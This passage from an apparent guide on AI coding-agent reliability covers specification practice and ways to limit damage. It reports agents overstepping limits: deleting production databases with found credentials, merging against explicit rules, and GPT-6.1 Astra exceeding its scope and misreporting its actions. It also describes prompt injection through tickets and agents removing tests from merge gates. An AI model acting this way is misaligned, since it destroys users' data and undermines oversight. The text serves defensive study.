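Kraishan found a negligible difference between Claude Code and people in the number of later edits to their changes. For every 100 lines in the original change, the median was 0.5 later edits for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but the typical Claude Code change was also almost ten times as long. Three later edits work out to 0.6 per 100 lines for a 500-line change and 6 for a 50-line change. Later edits also include new features, so the count doesn't measure repairs alone.

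Kraishan searched the added code for security smells, which are patterns that often accompany security problems, such as a password written directly into a program. At least one appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, perhaps because a longer change has more places for a pattern to appear. This kind of search finds only faults with recognisable wording. It would probably have missed the fault in the programmer's log described earlier, which let any user write into another person's chat, because code with that fault can look normal.

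Mazloomzadeh and colleagues tried to trace bugs to the changes that introduced them. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones from the same projects and periods. A program searched for later edits whose messages contained words such as "bug", "crash" or "fix", then attributed each bug to the change that had last modified the lines being edited. The share of changes linked to bugs was slightly smaller for agents than for people in all four parts of the period. The difference was statistically significant only in the last part, and very small even there.

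This is the most closely matched comparison of the group, but its detector is weak. In an earlier evaluation that the study cites, the tool found 67% of the changes known to have introduced bugs, and only 39% of the changes it flagged had actually introduced one. Errors on this scale can hide a difference between agents and people. Suppose, with invented rates, that 10% of people's changes and 15% of agents' changes introduce a bug. The tool would correctly flag 6.7% of the people's changes and wrongly flag about another 10.5%, or 17.2% in all. If it wrongly flagged the same share of the agents' changes, it would flag 20.5% of them in all. The agents' true rate would be 50% higher than the people's, but their flagged rate would be only about 20% higher. With an average of about 570 changes from each group in each part of the period, chance could easily obscure a gap of that size. The study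 is therefore good evidence against a very large difference between agents and people, but not against a moderate one.

### Running merged changes again

Qi and colleagues tested merged changes directly, so their results don't depend on someone noticing a fault. They chose 30 performance fixes by agents, built the program as it was before and after each fix, and timed both versions 12 times on each of three amounts of data. They counted a fix as successful if it made the program at least 5% faster on the largest amount and achieved any speed-up claimed for it. Eighteen fixes succeeded, three improved the program by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made it slower.

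The tests that came with the fixes were little help in telling these groups apart. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old program, they passed even without the fix. One test that Copilot wrote for another fix allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that had taken about 0.04 milliseconds before the change, so the test would still have passed if the operation had become 2,000 times slower.

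The researchers also generated new tests for the changed lines and compared the results of the two versions. In 14 of the 30 fixes, the program behaved differently in a way the description didn't mention. In ten of those, it failed or gave a different result on input it was supposed to handle. For example, one fix made a search through a list of stored items faster, but the search could no longer find an item if the items had been added in descending order. The project later repaired this fault. Another fix changed a limit on how often each client could call a service. Once more than 1,024 clients were active, it let through clients it should have blocked.

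These proportions don't apply to agents' changes in general. Qi and colleagues picked fixes that they could rebuild and run and that changed at least one test, and performance fixes are unusual because nobody can see a speed-up by reading the code. They didn't run human fixes in the same way, so those might have done no better. But the hidden changes in behaviour are relevant to other work, because an agent adding a form can also alter an existing function. Comparing old and new behaviour on generated input detected faults that the projects' own tests and any review had missed.

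### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how each study combines the agents. In Kraishan's data, the revert rate over all agent changes is 7.7%, well below the 11.5% for people, because Codex wrote about three quarters of those changes. If each of the five agents counts equally, the average is 11.0%, about the same as for people. An organisation that uses Devin or Claude Code learns little from the 7.7% average, and both averages describe 2025 versions of the agents.

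The results also depend on which projects and pull requests a study includes. Peralta and colleagues found that projects had merged 61% of 213 Claude Code pull requests, while Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that 76% of 219 had been merged. Both studies started from AIDev, but Peralta and colleagues kept only projects with a larger following and pull requests with human comments, while Mazloomzadeh and colleagues kept only Python projects and added later data. Similarly, 33% of rejections in Peralta and colleagues' sample left no usable evidence of the reason, while 61% in Qi and colleagues' study had no stated reason. The lower figure is expected because Peralta and colleagues excluded pull requests without human comments and counted a failed test as an explanation.

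Studies may also use similar names for different measures. According to a summary by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, Popescu and colleagues examined about 110,000 pull requests and found that agents' code was less likely than people's to survive and more likely to change again. Kraishan found that agents' code did not receive more later edits per line than people's. Code can disappear in one large rewrite or survive many small edits, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other.

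People also choose which tasks to give an agent, and in these projects they most often chose documentation, updates to dependencies, and tests. If agents get easier work and their changes still fail as often as people's, agents would probably do worse than people on the same work. No study of existing records can fully correct for this, but a company could test how the two compare by randomly assigning similar tasks to agents and programmers.

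The comparisons of reverts and bugs include only changes that a person or an automatic rule merged. They therefore measure something close to *p* × *m* in the earlier formula, the chance that a change is wrong and still gets through, rather than *p* alone. Many of these changes had little or no human review, but others were merged only after a person had asked for corrections, and the worst changes presumably never merged. A company that stops reviewing its agents' changes can't assume that its revert rate will stay the same, because *m* may rise.

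Finally, the fault rate per change can fall while the total number of faults grows. Suppose a company used to merge 100 changes a month, of which 5 were faulty. With agents it merges 300, of which 12 are faulty. The fault rate has fallen from 5% to 4%, but customers encounter more than twice as many faults each month, and the same programmers have to repair them. A study of pull requests would show an improvement, while the company's monthly incident count would probably rise. An organisation therefore needs the fault rate, the incident count and the number of changes merged to tell whether its agents have become less reliable or are just making more changes.

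## Writing a specification that can be checked

An agent can copy a design perfectly and still produce the wrong software, because a picture shows one state of a page at one screen size. The agent must decide the rest, including who may open the page and what the shop stores afterwards, and it often does so without telling anyone. A written specification settles these points beforehand, which lowers *p*, the chance of an error. It also lowers *m*, the chance that the checks miss an error, because it gives them something to compare the software with.

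Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, counted such silent decisions in code that language models wrote for 180 ambiguous requests. Every task had at least two, and the average was 3.8. One request asked for a system that checks a user's login details and returns a session token, which keeps the user signed in. In a typical answer of under a dozen lines, the model chose a weak method of protecting passwords, tokens with no expiry, and storage that loses every session when the program restarts. The login would still work in a demonstration. Assumptions about security appeared in only 3% of the tasks, versus 86% for assumptions about valid input, but one bad security assumption can make a whole system unsafe.

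### How often agents meet every requirement

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, ran the test closest to work inside a company. They had agents change existing software to meet 43 requirement documents from internal development records. A model then judged the code against 750 expert-approved acceptance criteria that the agents hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, averaging 78.1 out of 100, but it fully delivered only 6 of the 43 documents (14.0%). Full delivery required a score of at least 95 with no criterion entirely unmet. As with whole screens, an agent can score well on average and still leave many documents incomplete, because each document has about 17 criteria and missing one entirely is enough to fail.

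The tasks were much larger than a payment form, with a median of 1,465 changed lines in the accepted solution, so 14% isn't an estimate for small changes. Within the benchmark, scores had little to do with the size of the change or the length of the document, and more to do with how much the agent had to infer. Across eight models, the average score was 75.0 when the document left fewer than a quarter of the criteria implicit, and 56.8 when it left more than half implicit. This is only a correlation across 43 tasks, but it suggests that stating the implicit criteria in a specification helps more than making it longer.

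Errors also build up when one request follows another. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of twenty requests from real project histories. Agents that could complete most of the requests in isolation finished only about half of the chains, because later work relied on mistakes they hadn't noticed.

### Whether agents ask or guess

An agent with an incomplete specification could simply ask. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, a model that had the full requirements. It had to finish asking before it started coding, and it passed a task only if the software passed every acceptance test. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67%. For two other models, Li and colleagues also varied how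 much the agent could find out:

| Model | No questions allowed | Questions before coding | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking the client questions helped a lot, but it recovered only half to two thirds of the gain that complete requirements would have brought. Misunderstanding may explain part of the shortfall. Agents answered incorrectly on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained, depending on the model.

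Those agents were told to ask, whereas *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice for themselves that something is missing. People removed or obscured three to five facts in each task, and the agent could ask about them at any time. With full information, four models solved 67% to 85% of 150 software tasks, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. When the models had to decide when to ask, they solved 1% to 9% and asked about only 24% to 36% of the missing facts.

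This drop exaggerates the everyday risk because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking, and one unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. The models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are also no longer the newest. Still, *CONTRA* (2026) also reports that agents left to decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions. An organisation should therefore tell the agent to ask before it starts coding, and not rely on it to stop and ask partway through.

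The agent should look at the project before it asks questions. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, and asked about 11% of them when it had only the task description.

Someone should then write the answers into the specification. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had agents rebuild open-source projects from short, vague requests. On 50 of the smaller projects, it compared a complete requirements document with the vague request followed by a list of questions and answers. Four of the six models did better with the document. No model got more than 13 of the 480 projects entirely right, even with questions allowed.

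### Which details make a difference

*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) compared three ways of specifying a programming task. Onagh and Nayebi had 72 people who had taken courses in writing requirements solve one of two small tasks with GPT-4o, and ran 33 hidden tests on each result. One group wrote whatever prompts they liked. Another first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria and constraints. A third used a longer template that also covered what must always be true, what must never happen, which unusual cases could arise and how to choose between several valid results.

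Programs from people who prompted freely failed an average of 21.5 tests, compared with 19.7 for the short template and 11.4 for the longer one. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test. The longer template helped most with rules that must always hold, where the failure rate fell from 93% to 31%. The overall difference is large, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may infer more of what a specification leaves out.

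Specifications that included acceptance criteria were associated with more failed tests, which seems to count against including them. Onagh and Nayebi suspect that people wrote criteria for harder specifications. The template may also be a reason. The longer one, as printed, has no line for acceptance criteria, so the specifications that included them may mainly be those written with the short one. Either way, acceptance criteria don't help if they leave out the difficult cases.

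People who prompted freely also overestimated their programs' pass rate by about 23 percentage points, while those who used the longer template underestimated theirs by about 22. An author's confidence is therefore a poor reason to skip review, especially if the author wrote no specification.

### Five steps before the agent writes code

These findings support a five-step procedure. None of the studies timed the steps separately, so the times below are rough guesses for a single form.

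The first step is to list the page's states and screen sizes, which a designer can do in about ten minutes without reading any code. A form can be empty, partly filled in, waiting for an answer, successful or rejected, and people will use it on phones and desktop computers. The list prevents missing error messages and layouts that run off a small screen.

The specification should next state what must not change. This may take only a sentence or two, but the writer has to know what else uses the same code. Stating these limits helps prevent side effects such as the undisclosed behaviour changes that Qi and colleagues found in performance fixes.

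The next step is to turn each requirement into an acceptance criterion, which takes two or three minutes per requirement. A good criterion gives a situation, an action and an observable result. For example, "handle errors gracefully" is too vague to check and could be replaced with "after the bank declines a card, the order stays unpaid". Starting each criterion where the user starts also helps. In Liu and colleagues' test, 72% of the lost credit came from unfinished features and from parts that the agent hadn't connected to the rest of the program. The criterion "a customer who presses Checkout in the basket reaches the payment form" would reveal an unconnected form.

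Precise criteria can also make checking more reliable. Liu and colleagues' judging system agreed with human experts on 95.2% of the criteria when it had detailed conditions for each one, but on only 70.3% when it had just a short description. A simpler judge did no better with the detailed conditions, so they seem to help only if the judge also has a good method for finding the relevant code and combining its findings. Agents can turn criteria into tests, although *TestSuiteBench* (2026) found that they struggle to write strong tests.

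Once the criteria exist, the agent can read the project and list its assumptions before it edits anything. Reading the list may take a person five minutes, and it can reveal guesses about cases that the specification's writer never considered. The list will probably be incomplete. Wu measured how well models could list the assumptions in finished code, using a score that is 1 only if the list contains every real assumption and nothing else. The best score was 0.82, or 0.66 when each entry also had to name the right decision. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests another way to find gaps: producing two implementations independently and comparing their behavior. This roughly doubles the agent's work but needs little of a person's time until a difference appears.

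Finally, a person approves the plan, which should include the criteria, the corrected assumptions and the files the agent intends to change. This prevents a misunderstanding from spreading through the code. A person should do it because agents asked to review can barely tell correct from incorrect, according to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Approval might take 15 minutes, the maximum reading time that *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* recommends for a specification.

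Approval is useful only if the person reads the plan. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* and found that most users of specification tools read the documents only partially or had other agents review them. The organisation also has to make sure the agent waits for approval. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) distinguishes instructions an agent is asked to follow from mechanisms it cannot bypass, and "wait for approval" is only an instruction. Blocking edits until someone approves the plan is safer. Even then, approving the plan doesn't amount to supervising the change, because the person has seen only what the agent intends to do.

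### A payment form from one screenshot

Suppose the shop's designer gives the agent a desktop screenshot of a payment form. It shows a name, a card number, an expiry date, a security code, a total of $48 and a blue Pay button. The instruction is "Build this payment form and connect it to our card processor."

The agent could match every colour and still have to guess at each case below. The guesses are plausible examples, and the criteria are what one shop might specify.

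| Case | What the agent might guess | Criterion that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | The card processor will reject missing details | If a customer presses Pay without a card number, a message appears beside that field and the shop sends no payment request. |
| Loading | The page can stay as it is | From the press until the answer arrives, the button is inactive and reads "Processing". |
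| Declined card | A general error message is enough | After a decline, the page shows "Your card was declined", the order stays unpaid and the customer can try another card. |
| Double submission | The inactive button prevents it | Two payment requests for the same order, even from two browser tabs, produce only one charge. |
| No answer from the processor | The payment failed, so the customer should try again | After 30 seconds without an answer, the page shows "We are checking your payment", and no new attempt can start until the shop knows the result of the old one. |
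| Keyboard use | Customers will use a mouse | A customer can reach every field and the button with the Tab key, in the order shown, and can pay by pressing Enter. |
| Narrow screen | The desktop layout can shrink | In a window 320 pixels wide, every field and the button fit without sideways scrolling. |
| Who may see it | Anyone with the page's address | Only the signed-in customer who placed the order can open the page. Anyone else gets "Page not found". |
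| Stored data | Saving the card will be convenient next time | After a payment, the shop's database and logs contain at most the last four digits of the card number, and no security code. |

The designer adds one line about what must not change: gift-card payments and refunds work as before, and the agent doesn't edit their tests.

The agent then reads the shop's code and lists its assumptions. Most are harmless, such as that all prices are in dollars, but one is that the form will send the total to the server, which will charge that amount. A programmer who reads the list knows that a customer can alter anything the browser sends and could pay $1 for a $48 order. She adds a tenth criterion: the shop charges the total stored with the order, whatever amount the browser sends. The agent's plan also includes changes to the refund code. She asks why, learns that they would only tidy the code,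 and removes them before approving the plan.

By the estimates above, the whole process takes about an hour of people's time. The screenshot would have revealed none of these ten problems, and an ordinary test with a valid card would probably have missed most of them.

### What specification tools add

Several tools build this sequence into the agent's work. In Amazon's Kiro, for example, the user and the agent write requirements, then a design, then a list of tasks, before any code. There is little evidence that such tools improve the result.

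*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) tested a workflow based on GitHub's Spec Kit in 128 runs on 32 features. Checking each document against the existing code raised the quality score, which a model assigned on a scale from 1 to 5, by only 0.15. The comparison tested the effect of adding these checks, so it doesn't show whether writing a specification first is better than instructing the agent directly.

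Most of the practitioners that Agarwal and colleagues interviewed thought that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. On Reddit, one team that had used the method for months wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code".

Results also vary from run to run. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) cites the software consultant Böckeler's observation that precise specifications don't remove this variation. Liu and colleagues' data support this. When Qwen3.7-Max attempted the same documents three times, it met 68.4% of the criteria at least once but only 33.2% in all three attempts. An organisation therefore has to check each new result against the criteria, even if the same specification worked before.

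### How much to write down

Writing a specification that covers every case can take as much work as writing the code. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a redesign that affected 189 files, in a project with no tests to define correct behaviour and no human code review. Correcting the specification took 14 sessions averaging 35 minutes, or about eight hours in total, although the agent did much of the analysis. The sessions produced roughly 85 corrections, and the final document was 55 pages long. Few organisations would put that much work into specifying something as small as a form.

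But the specification only needs to cover cases where a wrong guess would be expensive. At the earlier rate of $60 for half an hour, a criterion that takes three minutes to write costs $6. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent handles double submission wrongly and the error reaches customers, costing $2,000 in refunds and complaints. Leaving out that criterion then costs $200 on average. If a slightly wrong border colour is equally likely but costs only $5, leaving out its criterion costs 50 cents on average. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is realistic.

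The practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study mostly skipped specifications for small tasks and bug fixes, though some decided by how much harm a failure could do. Potential harm is the better guide, since a three-line change to payment code can do more damage than a new help page. Eisele (2026) sets a similar standard in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, "enough specification to make correctness checkable", which is much less than a complete description of the program.

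The writer has to know in advance which cases could cause serious harm, and may miss some. In the example, the designer didn't think of the altered total, and the agent might not have listed it either. An organisation can reduce this risk by keeping standard criteria for payments, permissions, stored data and deletions, and adding to them whenever a defect gets past the checks. For instance, the rule about who may open the payment page would also work for the shop's order history and address book.

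## Limiting the damage a wrong change can do

A good specification makes errors less likely, but some will still get past every check. An organisation can reduce the damage those errors do (*S* and *L* in the formula for expected harm) and raise *u*, its chance of undoing them, even without a better agent.

Faulty code does damage after it is merged and customers start using it, but an agent can also do damage while it is still working, by running a command against a live system. No pull request exists at that point, so the merge gate can't stop the command. Two widely reported incidents seem to have happened this way.

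### The deletions at PocketOS and Amazon

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. Production is the system that customers use. The company's founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He writes that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a private copy of the system for trying things out, when it ran into a mismatch between login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, roughly a virtual disk, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

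To do that, the agent looked for an API token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletions. With a single request, which took nine seconds, the agent deleted the production database and apparently its backups too. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

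Railway eventually recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane and Railway's chief executive as saying that the recovery took 30 minutes once the two were in touch on the Sunday.

Crane and Railway disagree about why one request could do so much damage. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers and that the backups were on the same volume as the data. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that tokens limited to one project or environment were available, but concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. He also says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable.

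The recovery supports Railway's account of the backups, although customers can't plan around copies they don't know about. Railway and PocketOS may both be partly right about the tokens. Abdelwahab describes tokens that limit where a program can act, but apart from logins for outside apps, he mentions none that limit what it can do there. So PocketOS may have had no way to create a token that could manage domains but not delete data.

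The agent's reasons for the deletion are the least certain part of the story. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Landymore warns in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database* that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A model writes such an explanation after the event, and the explanation may not match what led to the action.

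The other incident was an outage of about 13 hours in mid-December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people who said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the usual approval from a colleague. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China.

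Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual action. It also says no customer contacted it about the interruption. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the company stressed that Kiro requests authorisation by default. Employees told the Financial Times about a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon first replied that this incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

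Amazon and its employees describe the cause differently, but the difference matters little to an organisation setting up its own agents. In both accounts, someone with broader permissions than intended used an agent that could act with those permissions, and no second person had to approve. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, reports that Amazon's retail business moved in March 2026 to require a senior engineer's approval for code written with AI help.

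### Five limits for an unattended agent

An agent that runs unsupervised needs a separate working environment so that its mistakes can't reach files and systems outside the task. This can be a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer) with a copy of the code and made-up customer data. A separate folder on a programmer's own computer offers much less protection. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion by Claude Code, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes it to links that make a folder stored elsewhere look like part of the current one. In a disposable machine, the same mistake would destroy only copies. The environment also has to block network access to production. The PocketOS agent was working in staging and still reached the live database.

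The agent also needs its own account with few privileges. If it runs under a programmer's login, it can do everything the programmer can, as Amazon's employees described. At the shop, the agent's account could only read the code, save changes to a separate copy and open pull requests. A mistake then can't spread to the payment system just because the programmer who started the agent manages it. With a separate account, the shop can also tell the agent's actions from people's in its records.

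Production passwords and tokens should not be anywhere the agent can read, so that it can't delete real data if it guesses wrong about which system it is addressing. Leaving them out of the agent's instructions isn't enough, because the PocketOS agent found its token by searching. Someone has to look for forgotten credentials in old scripts, settings files and the repository's history. Credentials that expire after a few minutes reduce the risk further. Abdelwahab says Railway's newer connection for agents uses short-lived tokens and stores none on the user's disk.

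The fourth limit is on changes to the merge gate, whose conditions are often partly defined in ordinary files alongside the code. An agent that can't get a test to pass could finish its task by removing that test from the list of required ones. The pull request would then show only passing checks, and the platform would merge it under the altered rules. To prevent this, a team can deny the agent's account permission to change the platform's settings and require a person to approve every change to the files that define the gate.

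Finally, the agent should be unable to run database commands that destroy data, and blocking these by permission is safer than blocking them by name. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells a developer's Reddit post about a deletion in July 2026. Claude Opus 5 ran a command meant to compare two versions of a database's structure. To make the comparison, the command wipes and rebuilds a scratch database, but the agent had given it the address of the real one. The command reset all 22 tables, including users and reviews. The database belonged to a personal project, and the developer could restore most of the content from backups and other sources.

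A filter for words such as "delete" would probably have let this command through, but a database account that can read tables and not remove them would have blocked it, whatever its name. Antipov recommends read-only access by default, a separate test database, and human confirmation before any command that deletes data or changes the database's structure.

These limits also prevent some useful work. For example, an agent that can't see the production database can't find out why a customer's order is stuck. The shop could give it a tool that looks up a single order by number and hides the customer's personal details. When a change needs to delete records, the agent can write the script and a person can run it.

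### Written rules and enforced permissions

Duncan Grazier develops a program called Whelk alone with a team of agents. In *Only the Human Merges* (2026), he reports that an agent merged a change on 24 September even though his instruction file contained a rule that agents never merge. Four days later, he enforced the rule with a permission on the server, which now refuses any agent's request to merge. He reports that no agent has merged since.

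Another of his rules, against writing comments in the code, remained only a written instruction in the file. Seven weeks after he introduced it, the agents had added about 1,200 comments. Grazier's explanation is that agents follow a written rule until they have a good local reason for an exception, and they can usually find one. This is one person's experience over a few months, but it fits how the two kinds of rule work. A model weighs a written rule against its other instructions and the task, whereas the server's refusal doesn't depend on the model.

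PocketOS had written rules too. Crane says that both Cursor's built-in instructions and his project's own rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked. He concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

More capable models still have this problem. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into Codex. The model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. But *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and that in some tests it misreported what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push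 through obstacles.

The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, behaved similarly in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute. It sometimes acted outside its permitted scope even after a written instruction set an explicit limit, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. This shows that a clear instruction isn't always enough, but not how often the problem would occur in ordinary coding, because OpenAI's standard safeguards were off and the model may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently. Since a model's report of its own actions can also be wrong, the organisation should rely on its server logs, which the agent can't edit.

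Most instructions can stay in a text file, because breaking a rule about naming or comments does little harm. Rules about who makes decisions should be enforced. On Grazier's project, an agent can't merge, mark a task as done, choose its next task, answer a question it has asked him, or start a release.

Enforced permissions can still fail if someone sets them up wrongly. AWS had a permission system in December, and Amazon said the fault was in how it was configured. A simple test is to log in with the agent's account and try each forbidden action on something harmless, such as merging an empty change or deleting a table in a test database. The test is worth repeating whenever someone changes the permissions.

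### Instructions hidden in designs and tickets

Some unwanted actions start with text that the agent reads during its work. A language model receives its user's request and the material for the task in much the same form, with no firm boundary between them, so it may follow an instruction in a customer's bug report, a design file or a web page as though it came from the user. An attacker can also alter the tool itself. McLaughlin's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* reports that a hacker got code into Amazon's coding assistant Q Developer that instructed it to delete data from customers' computers. In both situations, an outsider tries to use permissions that belong to someone else.

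The agent should therefore treat text inside designs, tickets and web pages as information about the task, never as a command. An organisation can put this in the agent's instructions, and a second model, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, can block some of the actions the agent takes if it obeys such text anyway. Neither is certain to work, so it is safer to limit the harm the agent could do by obeying a hostile instruction. At the shop, an agent that reads customers' tickets should have no access to passwords or customer records, and no way to send data to outside addresses. For a larger change, a person could read the ticket first and write the requirement into the specification, so the agent never sees the customer's text.

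### Releasing a change gradually

After the merge, the company can still limit how many customers a fault affects by releasing the change gradually. It gives the new version to a small share of customers, compares their errors with everyone else's, and increases the share in stages if nothing looks wrong. Suppose the shop takes 10,000 orders a day, the new address form makes 5% of orders fail, and the shop needs a day to notice. It loses 500 orders if every customer gets the form at once, but only about five if 1% of customers get it.

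A small share makes rare faults harder to find, however. Suppose the form fails for only one order in 2,000, perhaps because of an unusual type of address. At 1% of customers, the form handles 100 orders a day, and the chance of at least one failure on the first day is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The shop needs about 6,000 orders for a 95% chance of at least one failure. That takes 60 days if 1% of customers get the change and six days if 10% do, so it makes sense to set the length of each stage in orders rather than days. Someone also has to notice the failure. If the form drops flat numbers from addresses, the software reports no error, and the first sign may be a returned parcel a week later.

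A feature switch, or feature flag, is a setting that turns part of a program on or off without a new release. An agent can merge a new order form with its switch off, so the code goes into production while customers keep using the old form. Staff can then try the new form before any customer does, and if it loses orders later, someone can turn it off within seconds. But the switch controls only the code behind it, so if the agent also changed a shared function that formats addresses, that change affects every customer even when the switch is off.

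Without a switch, the company has to roll back to the earlier version, which is quick only if it has kept that version ready to run. The old version must also be able to read the current data. Suppose the agent's change replaces the single address field in the shop's database with separate fields for street and town. After a rollback, the old software tries to read a field that no longer exists, and the checkout fails for everyone. The shop can avoid this by adding the new fields first, filling both old and new for a while, and deleting the old field in a later change, once it no longer expects to roll back.

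### What a rollback can't undo

Some effects remain after the old version is running again, so the organisation has to limit them beforehand.

| Effect | Why the old version doesn't help | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | The old software finds the same empty database | Backups that the agent's account can't reach, and a waiting period before a deletion becomes final |
| Sent payments | The money is in someone else's account | A cap on payments per hour, with a person's approval above it |
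| Leaked passwords and tokens | Someone may have copied them | Short expiry times, and immediate replacement after a leak |
| Leaked personal data | Nobody can recall the copies | No real customer data in the agent's environment |

A company can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but it can't do the same for leaked personal data. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* mentions that OpenAI found more than 50 instances of its agents posting images from ChatGPT users to photo-sharing websites. Even after a company has such images taken down, it can't know who has already saved them.

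A backup contains only the data that existed when it was made, so restoring one system can leave it inconsistent with others. While PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, its newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them. Rehearsing a restoration would show how much data is missing afterwards and how long the process takes.

A waiting period is often the cheapest way to protect data. Before April 2026, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's website, but a deletion through the API was immediate. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour period to the API. For the earlier script that removed duplicate addresses, the expected harm was $1,020 with *u* at 0.5. If a waiting period raises *u* to 0.95, the expected harm falls to 0.02 × (0.95 × $2,000 + 0.05 × $100,000), or $138, with the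 same agent and the same checks. This works only if someone notices the mistake within the period, and 48 hours may be too short for records that the shop rarely uses.

### Incidents grow with the number of changes

Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* gives rare figures on incidents at a company that began merging many more changes. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, went from about 30 merges on a peak weekday in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026, while AI wrote a growing share of the code. It had about 18.5 incidents per quarter in 2024, then 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. Pull requests were about 2.5 times their earlier level in the first quarter and stayed roughly there in the second, after adjusting for weeks when merging was frozen.

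Over the two quarters, incidents at Honeycomb averaged about 2.3 times the 2024 level, while the number of incidents per change hardly moved. In the first quarter, incidents grew more slowly than changes, to 1.7 times the 2024 level, but in the second they reached 2.9 times. Honeycomb approved no pull requests automatically during this time, so human review didn't prevent the increase.

Honeycomb reports no spectacular failure caused by AI, such as a deleted database. It credits its defences, including barriers between parts of the system, feature switches and accounts with few privileges. Such failures are rare anyway, so one company's record over a few quarters can't prove that these defences were the reason. The report also cites Intercom, where downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while the number of releases doubled.

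Honeycomb now aims to limit the damage from each incident instead of holding the number of incidents steady. That is a demanding target because the number is growing quickly. With 53 incidents a quarter instead of 18.5, the average incident would have to do about 65% less damage to keep the total at its 2024 level.

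## Automated checks and AI reviewers

Automated checks lower *m*, the chance that an error goes unnoticed until after the merge. The quick ones should run first, so that a program that won't start never reaches an expensive reviewer. Anthropic's Claude Code team runs style checks, type checks, tests and a build, then an AI review for bugs and a separate one for security, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*. Any unresolved finding blocks the merge.

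### Build and type checks

A build turns source code into a program that can run. It fails if a file is missing or the code breaks the rules of the programming language. A type checker compares how the code uses each piece of data with the kind of data the programmer declared. If the shop's payment function expects a whole number of cents and the new form passes it the text "$48.00", the type checker reports a mismatch. These checks also catch calls to functions that don't exist, which language models sometimes invent.

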